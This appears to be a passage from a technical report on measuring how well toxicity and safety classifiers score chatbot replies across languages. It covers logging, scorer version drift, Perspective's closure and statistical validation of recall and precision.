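Among the other languages, HurtLex flagged more harmless text and missed less hate in those where more of its entries matched. Much of the implicit hate it caught contained an identity term, such as "gay" or "black", and the same terms caused many of its false alarms. The toxicity classifier had a similar trade-off because its scores varied by language. Its typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so the same threshold of 0.5 produced more misses in French and more false alarms in Portuguese.

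To separate poor thresholds from poor judgment, the team measured how well each system ranked implicit hate above the contrast cases, using the area under the ROC curve. They compared this with the judgments of the native speakers who had labelled the cases when the tests were built. A person gives only a yes or no, so the team averaged the share of hateful cases and the share of harmless cases that each person got right, which for yes-or-no answers equals the area under the curve. These are the results, with nine languages averaged:

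| | Nine other languages | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HurtLex | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Classifier | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Of the 55 pairs of system and language, 51 scored reliably lower than the native speakers, by 6 to 55 points. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the native speakers' score was unusually easy to match because they had labelled 55% of the harmless cases as hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch.

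The two larger guards did much better than the small one in nine languages but were hardly better in Arabic or romanised Hindi. PolyGuard's training data includes both languages, so listing a language as supported, or even training on it, doesn't guarantee useful scores. Native speakers could tell the hateful Arabic cases from the non-hateful ones, so the cases were readable. PolyGuard raised more false alarms in Arabic than in any other language and missed more hate there than in any language except Hindi, so changing the threshold alone wouldn't fix the problem.

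The study's cases are short and artificial, and each language has only about 20 templates for implicit hate, so small differences between languages mean little. For the two larger guards, the differences in false alarms were no greater than chance would produce. The cases aren't translations of one another, so some languages may simply have harder ones. The guards are designed to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, but the team used them to detect hate speech. None of the eleven languages is really short of data, so the gaps could well be wider for languages that are, such as Hausa or Khmer.

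The researchers also have a commercial interest. Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq, which sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, and Kingston advises it. Their argument that scoring should be based on what a message does rather than on its words fits the company's approach. They did not test any Tuteliq product, and they published their code and the result for every case, so others can check the error rates.

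### Vendors' claims and outside tests

OpenAI reported in 2024 that its omni-moderation model improved on its predecessor by 42% on an internal test of 40 languages, with gains in 98% of them. The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). Multiples this large mainly reflect how poorly the old model did in those languages. If they refer to the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the measure in OpenAI's chart, the old score for Telugu can't have been above 0.16, because the maximum is 1. The announcement doesn't include miss rates or false-positive rates by language.

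Kumar and colleagues tested omni-moderation and two other commercial services on prompts in English and other languages. Each cell gives the F1 in English and then the F1 in the other languages:

| Scorer | RTP-LX | MultiJail | XSafety | OpenAI's test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 87.5 / 74.1 | 82.6 / 66.9 | 58.0 / 22.5 | 74.4 / 68.1 |
| Google | 90.4 / 83.2 | 83.1 / 80.9 | 50.4 / 41.8 | 59.6 / 53.9 |
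| Perspective | 97.1 / 82.0 | 53.8 / 45.4 | 27.6 / 6.6 | 69.4 / 64.2 |
| PolyGuard | 91.3 / 83.2 | 93.9 / 86.4 | 72.1 / 35.3 | 74.4 / 69.5 |

Every scorer did worse outside English on all four tests. Some of that drop may come from lower scores in other languages, which a separate threshold for each language could correct. RTP-LX is probably the fairest of the four tests for ordinary toxicity, because people translated and labelled its toxic prompts. Language models supplied the labels for MultiJail and XSafety, and Google Translate produced the non-English versions of OpenAI's test set.

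Results for chatbot replies matter more for output scoring. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared guards on two multilingual sets of replies, one from PolyGuard's developers and one from NVIDIA. On these sets, respectively, OpenAI's omni-moderation had F1 scores of 0.60 and 0.57, Qwen3Guard 8B scored 0.71 and 0.77, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B scored 0.75 and 0.69. PolyGuard scored 0.57 on its own developers' set, although Kumar and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues had both measured 0.74 for the same model on that set. Differences in how teams run a test can evidently be as large as the differences between products.

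Zhao and colleagues also built a test from AI regulations, covering 13 language settings, most of them with plenty of data. They used language models to write the cases in each language rather than translate them. OpenAI's scorer caught at most 1% of the violations. This is weak evidence of how well it handles different languages, because many of the rules concern matters outside OpenAI's harm categories.

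The number of languages a classifier's developers list is a weak guide to its accuracy in any one language. Qwen3Guard's developers list 119 and PolyGuard's list 17, yet the 8B Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the implicit hate in romanised Hindi, while PolyGuard missed 40%.

Salesforce asks developers to specify the correct locale (language and region) in each request so that toxicity detection is as accurate as possible, and warns that region-specific language makes harmful content harder to identify. Its guide to toxicity scoring gives no error rates by language and doesn't explain what the locale changes. A deployer can test whether the locale affects scores by scoring the same French reply with a French and an English locale. If the scores differ, an application that sends its default locale with every request is getting less accurate scores than it could.

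### Translating before scoring

A deployer can also translate each text into English and give the translation to an English scorer. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, compared this with scoring in the original language, using human-written, human-labelled posts and comments in 17 languages. The researchers measured ranking by the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

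Translating text before classifying it worked better in 13 of 16 languages than using a classifier trained on a different kind of text, such as one trained on social media posts and used on video comments. Most deployers have only that kind of classifier available. Translating first worked better than a classifier trained on the same kind of text in only three of the seven languages where one was available.

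The 13 wins probably overstate translation's advantage. For each language, the researchers compared the best of many combinations of translator and English classifier with the best of a few classifiers for the original language. Trying more options raises the chance of a high score, and a deployer without labelled texts wouldn't know which combination to choose. When the same multilingual classifier was used on both the original texts and their translations, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

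Translation helped most in languages with a lot of web text and good translation systems. It is therefore least dependable in languages with the least labelled data, where deployers need it most. It may also remove what makes a text harmful, for example by replacing a slur with a neutral word.

Language models sometimes refuse to translate toxic text. If an application scores the refusal instead of the text, it will probably record a harmful reply as safe. Fine-tuning a model for translation reduced refusals but could make detection worse in languages with little data. NVIDIA's team chose Google Translate for *CultureGuard* partly because it doesn't refuse harmful text.

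In languages with little data, ordinary toxicity classifiers scored the English translations better than language-model judges did in six of seven cases. The study didn't include specialist guards such as Qwen3Guard, which may do better on the original text. For a language where the guard is known to be weak, such as Arabic, a deployer could score both the original and the translation and flag a reply if either score is high. This would catch more harm but also add false alarms.

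## What is logged and how model updates change the record

A deployer that discovers its scorer is weak in Arabic will want to find the Arabic replies it has already sent. It can do this only if it logged each reply's language, scores and scorer version. Salesforce and OpenAI supply the scores, but the deployer may have to record the language and scorer version itself.

### Salesforce's record

Salesforce returns each generated text and its ID in an object called `generation`. This object contains `contentQuality`, which holds the results of the quality checks. The toxicity results are in `contentQuality` under `scanToxicity`, which holds the `isDetected` flag and the category scores. If one request produces three drafts, each draft has its own flag and scores.

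Salesforce also copies the results to its data platform, Data 360 (formerly Data Cloud). *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud* (Bhonsle, 2024) describes the tables, which hold the prompt, the reply, the scores, any feedback, and tags for details such as the prompt template. Feedback includes a thumbs up or down and what the user did with the reply, such as editing it or asking for another.

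The scored text may differ from the text the user read. Salesforce's Trust Layer scores a reply before restoring the customer's name, and an application can then translate the reply or split it into several. Salesforce keeps the changed version in a separate table. A reviewer who finds a low score beside a French reply should therefore check whether the scorer received the French text or an English original.

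Two of Bhonsle's sample queries can also mislead. One is supposed to list all prompts, with feedback where available, but it leaves out every reply that got none. The other looks for violence scores of at least 0.8 but compares them as text instead of numbers. This works for "0.95", but if the database wrote 0.00009 as "9.0E-5", the query would return that too, because "9" sorts after "0". Converting the scores to numbers first avoids this.

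Salesforce's list of fields stored with the flag includes a date and a link to the scored text, but not the scorer's version, its threshold or the language. Its field list for category scores also omits these three. The deployer can at least copy the language settings from its own request, where Salesforce lets it set the languages of the prompt and the expected reply separately.

Data 360 stores this data only if the customer opts in. Salesforce says the data appears within 24 hours of turning collection on, and that turning it off leaves a gap in reports. Someone reading the reports later could mistake the gap for a period of low activity.

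### OpenAI's inline results

On 4 June 2026, OpenAI began returning moderation scores in the same response as the generated text, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Inline Moderation Scores in the Responses API* (2026). The developer names a scorer in the request and gets back one result for the input and another for the output, so the developer no longer needs to call the scorer separately.

Inline scoring doesn't stop the model from answering a harmful prompt. In *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one reply recommends calling the separate scorer first to keep such prompts from reaching the model.

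The moderation result for either the prompt or the reply can be an error message instead of a set of scores, so a log may contain scores for only one of them. OpenAI tells developers to check the type of result before reading it. Its JavaScript example also stops if the response contains no moderation results.

When an application streams a reply, showing the text as the model writes it, OpenAI's scores arrive only at the end, presumably because its scorer judges the text as a whole. By then the user may have read a harmful reply. A deployer can hold the text back until the scores arrive, which gives up the benefit of streaming, or show it at once and remove it if the scorer flags it. If the text is removed after being shown, the log should record that the user saw it first, because an entry of "blocked" would suggest that nobody did.

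The results can also fail to show which version of the scorer produced them. The full sample result in OpenAI's guide gives the model as "omni-moderation-latest", an alias that OpenAI can point to a new model at any time. A deployer can instead call the dated version OpenAI lists, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, to know which model produced its scores. That version's behaviour should stay the same.

### A minimal log entry

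The entry below records an invented case at a company that doesn't mask names. Its chatbot wrote "Dick will call you back on Tuesday," and the profanity list matched the first word.

| Field | Example | Reason to store it |
|---|---|---|
| Request ID and time | 48213; 4 December 2026, 10:14 | Connects the entry to the prompt and to any complaint |
| Text or protected reference | Encrypted copy 48213-R | Lets a reviewer read, and a new scorer rescore, exactly what the old one received |
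| Detected language | English; the application declared en_US | Error rates differ by language, and a mismatch reveals a wrong setting |
| Rule-list version | profanity-en 37 | A new word can raise the number of flags overnight |
| Matched rule | "dick", whole word, characters 1–4 | Shows which entry to correct |
| Model version | classifier 4.2 | Scores from different versions may not be comparable |
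| Scoring status | Complete | Separates a true zero from a failure |
| Category scores | Model alone: profanity 0.03, hate 0.01, violence 0.00 | Lets the deployer test other thresholds later |
| Threshold | 0.50 in each category; any rule match also flags | The same scores can produce a different flag under different settings |
| Action taken | Held at 10:14, sent at 10:21 | Shows what the user saw, and when |
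| Reviewer's verdict | Harmless; a name | Provides the label for measuring errors |

The deployer can tell from this entry that the rule caused the false alarm, since the model scored the reply at 0.03 for profanity. The fix is to add an exception to the list, because retraining the model would not affect the rule. If the log held only a combined profanity score of 1, the deployer could not distinguish this case from one in which the model itself gave a score of 1.

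A hybrid scorer needs a version number for its rules and another for its model because the two change separately. Salesforce's scorer, for example, could flag more profanity after a change to its word list even if its DistilBERT model stayed the same.

The language field is useful even when the scorer has no language setting. Salesforce supports toxicity detection in English, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Japanese. If a customer and the chatbot write to each other in Dutch, the log may contain ordinary-looking scores even though Salesforce doesn't list Dutch as supported.

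### Missing scores and zeros

If a scorer fails and the application records a score of 0, an outage looks like an improvement in safety. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies a day and the scorer normally flags 1% of them. One day, scoring fails for 2,000 replies, and the scorer flags 80 of the other 8,000. The flag rate drops to 0.8% if the application stores the failures as zeros. If it marks them as missing and excludes them from the rate, the rate stays at 1% and the deployer knows that 2,000 replies have not been checked.

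Failures are seldom spread evenly. Long texts may time out more often, and texts in some languages may all fail. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes an archive of Perspective scores that records the reason for each failure. The team submitted 6,162,826 texts and got scores for 95.7% of them. Most of the 265,208 failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Finnish and Turkish. If the team had recorded these failures as zeros, Finnish might have appeared to be one of the least toxic languages in the collection.

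A score can also be meaningless when nothing has failed. OpenAI's scorer can't score images for harassment or hate, and the guide says it returns 0 for these categories when it gets only an image. But the war-film frame in the guide has a harassment score of 0.0012. A separate field reliably shows which inputs each score applies to, and its list for harassment is empty. An application should store "not scored" whenever the list is empty, whatever the score.

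Changes to the categories create the same problem. Bhonsle listed eight categories in July 2024, including "toxicity" and "biased". A complete Salesforce response from that month had only six and lacked both of these. A dashboard that fills in missing categories with 0 would make it look as if the chatbot had never produced a biased reply.

### Why a log of flagged texts can't reveal misses

Storing only flagged replies takes less space and keeps less personal data, but it prevents reviewers from measuring the miss rate. They can still measure precision. In the first example of 10,000 replies, the scorer flagged 278, of which 80 were harmful. The log would contain the same 278 replies whether the scorer had missed 20 harmful ones or 2,000.

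A deployer also can't use such a log to work out the effect of a lower threshold. With scores for every reply, it can count how many more would have been flagged at 0.3 than at 0.5. Scores take little space, so the deployer can keep them for all replies and store full text only for the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest. Reviewers can then label the sample to estimate how many harmful replies the classifier missed.

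### Retention, access and privacy

Salesforce's agreement with OpenAI prevents OpenAI from keeping the prompts and replies it processes for Salesforce's customers. OpenAI would normally store them for a time to check for abuse, but Salesforce does its own moderation. The audit trail may therefore be the only record of a harmful reply, which makes it both valuable and sensitive.

The log contains both the original prompt and the masked one, so masking hides a customer's name and card number from the outside model but not from an employee who can open the log. Salesforce suggests that administrators check the masking with a report that lists both versions, which lets anyone who runs the report read the card numbers.

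Stored scores can also be private. A high self-harm score on a customer's message reveals something about that person for as long as it is attached to an account number, even after the deployer has deleted the message. One safeguard is to keep the texts and the link to the account in a store that only reviewers can open, and to record each time someone opens it. ServiceNow's *Reference for Generative AI Controller* describes a narrower restriction, which limits access to AI logs related to human resources in the company's business software.

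Keeping the scores without the text protects privacy better but leaves less evidence. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread advises logging each moderation result under the deployer's own request ID, and storing the message only if there is a legal reason. Such a log can prove that a check took place, but without the message no one can find out whether the check was right or rescore the message with a newer model. Storing a hash of the text has the same limits, and it protects short texts poorly because anyone who guesses the text can confirm the guess.

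How long to keep the text depends on its use. A month may be enough to handle complaints but too short to compare this year's scorer with last year's. eesel AI's *Salesforce Einstein Trust Layer*, a guide from another software vendor, says that customers set the retention period in Data 360 and that Salesforce keeps the data for 30 days for compliance. ServiceNow offers a setting for tracking generated content beyond six months. A reasonable compromise is to delete most texts early, keep scores without account numbers for longer, and permanently keep a small set of invented or anonymised texts for testing new versions.

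### What happened when researchers rescored old texts

An unrecorded update can change a safety statistic even when every text stays the same. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured this with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them in a toxic way. The collection came with Perspective scores from 2020 or earlier. Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same openings again in February 2023:

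| | Published scores | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Openings scored above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average toxicity score | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The number of openings that counted as toxic fell by 46%. The figure in the paper's text is 49%, which doesn't match the counts in its table. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

Many of the largest changes were improvements. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Scores rose sharply for several openings with compound swear words that the old version had missed. These are extreme cases and don't prove that the new version was better overall. Old and new scores can't be compared directly, even when the change is a clear improvement.

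Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University. HELM had been running for less than six months, and it kept each model's original scores when it added new models. Its main toxicity measure was the share of generated texts that Perspective classified as toxic. Rescoring changed that share for 13 models and the rank for 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped from 31st to 34th although its share stayed at 10.1%.

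The models' scores were close, so small changes could move a model several places in the ranking. The least toxic models hardly moved. Many of these came from Cohere, where the researchers worked, but the researchers published their data and code so that others could check the result.

Old scores can also make a new method look better than it is. UDDIA, a technique for reducing toxicity, had an average worst-case score of 33.2% when its developers published it. A few months later, the same texts scored 23.6%. The developers had compared UDDIA with rival techniques whose scores they copied from an earlier paper. In such a comparison, the new method's lower score may come partly from an update to the scorer.

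Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it couldn't announce them all. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore recommend recording the date of every score. They also suggest that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore it each time they add a model. If the control scores change, every older result needs rescoring.

A deployer can do the same each week. Suppose the share of flagged replies falls from 2% to 1%. The scorer has probably changed if flags on the control set also fall by half, whereas the chatbot's replies have probably changed if those flags stay the same. The set should include many texts that score near a threshold, because an update can change whether these are flagged while obvious threats still score near 1 and plain greetings near 0.

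### Perspective's closure

Jigsaw is closing Perspective, and nobody will be able to rescore text with it after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers no help with moving to another service. A deployer that still uses Perspective has until then to score its control set with both Perspective and the replacement. Without those paired scores, it won't be able to tell whether a change in scores in January comes from its chatbot or from the new scorer.

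Researchers face the same problem on a larger scale. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluation of language models | 61 |
| Measurement of online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering of training data | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

Some of these papers made claims that the tool couldn't support, using its toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility without saying that these differ from toxicity. Gervais and colleagues (2025), whom the survey cites, compared Perspective's scores with human judgments of incivility in congressional tweets and found an F1 of at most 0.33 at any threshold. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its documentation didn't mention, so researchers who scored long essays measured only the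 openings. The survey gives examples of these mistakes but doesn't count how many of the 241 papers made each one.

Using Perspective for several jobs at once could also hide its errors. Researchers used it to label training examples, to filter flagged texts out of training data, and then to grade the finished models. If it rates harmless African American English as toxic, a developer that filters with it will remove much of that dialect, and the model will learn to write less of it. Perspective will then give the model low toxicity scores, which the developer will see as a success because the scores don't show what the filter removed. The same problem can arise when a deployer trains its chatbot to avoid flags and then reports the drop in flags as proof of safety.

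The archive of 5.9 million scored texts will preserve part of the record. It covers 77 datasets, which the team scored between 22 May and 28 August 2026. Each entry has a text identifier, six category scores, the declared and detected languages, and the time of the query. The time is the closest available substitute for a version number, which Perspective never provided. If Jigsaw updated the model during those three months, the archive mixes two versions. The archive leaves out the texts themselves, which limits the spread of abusive material, but some entries will become useless as the original posts disappear.

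Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a replacement. The main ones are:

- Every result should name a fixed version of the scorer that others can cite.
- The developers should say exactly what the score measures and where it stops being valid.
- The scorer should accept context, such as who is speaking and who is the target.
- The score should reflect how far people agree that a text is harmful, instead of the model's confidence.
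- The developers should test and report accuracy separately for each language.
- The tool should be open source, independent of any company and separate from the systems it grades.
- Outside auditors should check it continuously, and several institutions should share the cost.

The team acknowledges that some of these conflict with privacy. A scorer that uses the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation needs more personal data than one that uses a single sentence, and any log that lets a reviewer reproduce its decisions needs that data too.

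The team also argues that no available classifier meets the first two requirements together, and it criticises OpenAI for offering only a changeable alias. OpenAI also lists a dated version, so the criticism is too harsh on the first requirement. But OpenAI decides how long that version remains available, and a deployer can't keep a copy. A deployer using an open model can store the weights alongside the log and rescore an old reply years later.

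## How a deployer should validate the scores

A deployer with complete logs can reproduce every score but doesn't know how many of the scores are right. To find out, people have to label a sample of the product's own replies. Microsoft says in the *Transparency Note* for its moderation service that no estimate of accuracy applies to every use, and it tells customers to test the service on real data before they deploy it. A deployer that looks at the scores before the sample is labeled may end up defining harm as whatever the scorer catches.

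### Writing down the harm and the response

For each category, the deployer first writes down what counts as harm in this product and what a flag will trigger. Examples on both sides of the line help more than long definitions. A bank might start with these:

| Category | Harmful | Harmless | What a flag triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | "Pay by Friday or we'll come to your house." | "I'm sorry you were mugged. I'll cancel the card." | A person checks the reply before it goes out |
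| Hate | A claim that customers from one country are dishonest | An explanation of why that claim is racist | A person checks the reply before it goes out |
| Profanity | Swearing in the chatbot's own words | A rude shop name copied from a bank statement | The chatbot writes a new reply |

What the deployer does with flagged text determines which errors matter most. Artificial Analysis suggests that consumer chat and creative tools should favour letting harmless text through, while clinical and child-safety tools should favour catching harm. The deployer should also set its pass marks before seeing the results. For instance, it might decide to block replies automatically only if at least 90% of flags are correct. Without a mark set in advance, it could easily see a result of 70% and decide that was good enough.

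### Sampling real replies

The deployer then draws random replies from its log, covering several ordinary weeks and every language and feature. A new product has no log, so staff or pilot customers have to create one by using it. The sample should contain whole replies. According to Microsoft's note, its service is more accurate on shorter texts, so a test on single sentences could overstate a scorer's accuracy.

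An error in a generated email sent to 50,000 customers matters more than an error in a chatbot reply, which usually has one reader. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest accounts for audience size by measuring the share of views that go to harmful posts instead of the share of posts that are harmful. A deployer can similarly count each email once per recipient.

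A deployer should sample flagged and unflagged replies separately. If the scorer flags 1% of replies, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten flagged replies, too few to measure precision. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the same problem in legal document searches, where retrieved documents correspond to flagged replies. In most of Webber's simulations, assigning about 20% of the labels to retrieved documents and 80% to the rest gave nearly the narrowest possible confidence interval for recall. That split leaves fewer labels for measuring precision, so a deployer that plans to block replies should assign a larger share to flagged replies.

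### Labelling without the scores

Fluent speakers of each language label the replies using the written definitions. They shouldn't see the score, the flag or which sample a reply came from, because this information can influence their labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotes from community discussions by theme and gave some of them suggestions from a language model. The people with suggestions weren't faster, but they felt more confident, and they adopted so many suggestions that the overall pattern of labels changed significantly. Grading the model against these labels raised its measured performance. The study covered themes rather than harms, but labelling either requires judgment, so a labeller who sees a violence score of 0.9 is probably more likely to answer "harmful".

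At least two people should label each reply independently, and the deployer should measure their agreement for each language and category. Percent agreement is misleading when harm is rare. Suppose two people label 1,000 replies and each marks ten as harmful, with only five in common. They agree on 99% of the replies, but their kappa is 0.49, and they agree on only a third of the replies that either marked.

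Low agreement between labellers often means that the definitions are unclear, in which case the deployer should rewrite them and try again on fresh replies. If labellers understand a definition but still disagree, a third person can decide, but the deployer should keep the original votes. If its labellers can't agree on what counts as harassment, the deployer has a weak case for blocking harassment automatically.

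### Estimating how much the scorer misses

Precision is easy to measure, because the deployer only has to label flagged replies. Recall is harder because the missed replies are scattered among a much larger number of harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot wrote 100,000 replies and the scorer flagged 1,000. Reviewers label all the flagged replies and find 400 harmful, so precision is 40%. They also label a random 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged replies and find two harmful ones. Scaling up gives:

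estimated misses = 99,000 × 2 / 1,000 = 198

estimated recall = 400 / (400 + 198) = 67%

Two is a very small number to base this on, since another random sample could easily have contained none or five. The Wilson interval shows how much this matters. For a share p in a sample of n, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% interval (z = 1.96) for the harmful share of unflagged replies is 0.055% to 0.726%. That range corresponds to between 54 and 719 missed harmful replies, which puts recall, the share of harmful replies the scorer catches, between 36% and 88%.

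A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), would put the lower limit for the harmful share below zero. Webber applied a formula of this type to a legal search and got an upper limit for recall of 107%. If reviewers label only a sample of the flagged replies, the 400 is also an estimate and the range for recall widens. Webber then recommends simulating many plausible totals for both groups and taking the middle 95% of the resulting recalls.

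Small samples can also make a scorer look perfect. If reviewers label 100 unflagged replies and find nothing harmful, estimated recall is 100%, but the Wilson interval goes down to about 10%. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own system an incentive to label less. A deployer should report the interval and the number of labels with any recall figure, and ask vendors to do the same.

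A filter can have high overall accuracy and still miss most toxic text. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on about 1.7 million reader comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. It classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word. Wei and colleagues argue that it should mean precision and recall.

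Labelling mistakes can matter as much as chance. If a labeller wrongly marks two in 1,000 harmless replies as harmful, those mistakes alone would produce the estimate of 198 misses. A second person should therefore check every unflagged reply labelled harmful.

This problem is worse when a language model does the labelling, because nobody may look at the individual results. Pinterest uses language models to label its samples, at about 95% less than the cost of human review. Dobi and colleagues give a correction for their errors:

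true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the labeller's false-positive rate and r is its recall. If the measured share is 0.2%, f is 0.1%, and r is 90%, then the true share is 0.11%. That would lower the estimated misses to 110 and raise the scorer's estimated recall to 78%. But measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% takes thousands of human labels, so for a small sample it is simpler to have people check the texts the labeller marked as harmful.

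### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Labelling more replies narrows the range, but slowly. Wei and colleagues' standard is to estimate a share to within 20% of its value. To meet it for a harmful share of 0.2%, a deployer would need to label about 48,000 randomly chosen replies.

Many missed replies probably score just below the threshold, so a deployer can label more of those and correct for it afterwards. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and 4,000 of the unflagged replies score between 0.2 and 0.5. Reviewers label 1,000 of these and find 45 harmful ones. They also label 3,000 of the other 95,000 and find none. Each harmful reply counts for as many replies as its group's sampling rate implies:

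estimated misses = 45 × 4,000 / 1,000 + 0 × 95,000 / 3,000 = 180

The table compares this with random sampling, and with a case in which the misses are no more common near the threshold than elsewhere:

| Sample of unflagged replies | Harmful replies found | Estimated recall | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 2 | 67% | 36–88% |
| 4,000 at random | 8 | 67% | 51–80% |
| 1,000 near the threshold and 3,000 others | 45 and 0 | 69% | 56–75% |
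| The same, with misses spread evenly | 2 and 6 | 67% | 49–81% |

The last two ranges combine the Wilson intervals of the two groups by squaring each group's margin of error, adding the squares and taking the square root. With 4,000 labels, random sampling gives a range of 29 points. The targeted sample, with the same number of labels, gives a range of 19 points if most of the misses are near the threshold and 32 points if they are spread evenly.

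A deployer can't assume it is in the first situation. A scorer that doesn't recognise polite hate or hate in romanised Hindi may score it as low as a greeting, so the large group of low-scoring replies always needs a substantial sample. In the third row, one harmful reply among the 3,000 would represent about 32 missed ones and move the range to 52–71%.

A deployer can also use the sample near the threshold to estimate the effect of lowering it. Flagging every reply that scores 0.2 or higher would catch about 180 more harmful replies and add about 3,820 false alarms, or about 21 for each additional harmful reply caught.

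In simulations by Wei and colleagues, the best version of this method needed about half as many labels as random sampling. They recommend dividing the texts into groups of equal size by score, labelling a small pilot sample from each group, and spending the remaining labels where the pilot results vary most. They sorted the texts with a separate classifier, which is a good idea for a deployer too, because it may give high scores to texts that the classifier being validated missed. Sorting with a poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as people supply the labels.

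Pinterest's version makes each post's chance of selection proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, instead of using fixed groups. In three policy areas, this raised the share of harmful posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. But targeting high-scoring posts too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the risk score narrowed the range by about 46%, while using its fourth power made the range 2.9 times wider than using the score itself. With such extreme weights, the few low-scoring posts sampled each represent very many others, so the estimate depends on a handful of labels.

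### Setting thresholds on one part and testing on another

The deployer randomly splits its labelled replies into two parts, keeping replies from the same conversation together. It uses the first part to choose a threshold for each category, weighing the harm from misses against the harm from false alarms, and the second to measure the error rates it will report. If it used the same replies for both, the measured error rates would be too low, because the thresholds would be partly fitted to chance patterns in that sample. If the deployer adjusts a threshold after seeing results on the second part, it needs fresh labelled replies for the final test.

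Microsoft's note suggests starting with 50 texts per category and repeating the process. Fifty texts are enough to reveal a badly wrong setting but not to approve a scorer. If the scorer misses 5 of 50 harmful texts, its true miss rate could be between 4% and 21%. Even if it flags none of 50 harmless texts, its false-positive rate could be as high as 7%, or about 7,000 false alarms in 100,000 mostly harmless replies.

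### Adding contrast cases and attempts to provoke harm

A random sample contains few examples of rare but predictable situations, so the deployer also needs functional tests like those in *HateCheck*. The bank could write harmless replies that report a mugging, quote an insult from a complaint, refuse to help with a threat, or repeat a customer's unusual surname. Each should be paired with a harmful reply that uses similar words, because a scorer that flags nothing would pass every harmless case.

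Twenty different test sentences are more useful than one sentence repeated with twenty different names, because cases from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. In the implicit-hate tests by Sabadin and colleagues, this made the gaps between languages expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as with independent cases.

Salesforce (2025) warns, in a report published by the OECD, that a toxicity score doesn't show how often a model produces toxic text or how severe that text is. When one of Salesforce's models does badly on a safety measure, testers try to provoke that kind of failure. A deployer can do the same with its chatbot and run the replies through its scorer, which gives it realistic harmful examples that are rare in ordinary traffic. Salesforce adds that a model trained on a public test set may do especially well on it, so the deployer shouldn't publish its own test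 cases.

### Testing the rules and the model separately

A hybrid scorer such as Salesforce's needs three sets of results, for the rules alone, the model alone and the two together. The most useful numbers are the texts that only one part flags. In this invented test, people have labelled 200 harmful texts and a random 2,000 harmless replies:

| Flagged by | Harmful texts | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
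| Both parts | 60 | 2 |
| Rules only | 6 | 38 |
| Model only | 84 | 30 |
| Neither | 50 | 1,930 |

Together, the rules and the model catch 75% of the harmful texts, compared with 72% for the model alone, but the false-positive rate rises from 1.6% to 3.5%. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, adding the rules would catch about three more harmful replies in every 100,000 replies and raise about 1,900 more false alarms. Before dropping the word list, the deployer should check which words caused the 38 extra false alarms. Two or three entries may be responsible for most of them, and the deployer might be able to remove those without losing any of the six extra catches.

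The combined score still needs its own test, because a weighted average or an exception rule can make it behave differently from the rules or the model alone. If the vendor returns only the combined score, the deployer can test only the whole system and has to ask the vendor for results on each part.

### Comparing languages

Some language will always come last, even if the scorer treats all of them equally. Suppose its true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages, and the deployer tests 100 cases per language. The average language will have ten errors, but the count will typically vary by about three in either direction. With ten languages, the best and worst results will on average be about three times that far apart, so a gap of about nine points is normal. Sabadin and colleagues simulated the expected gap, in percentage points, for different numbers of languages:

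| Languages compared | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
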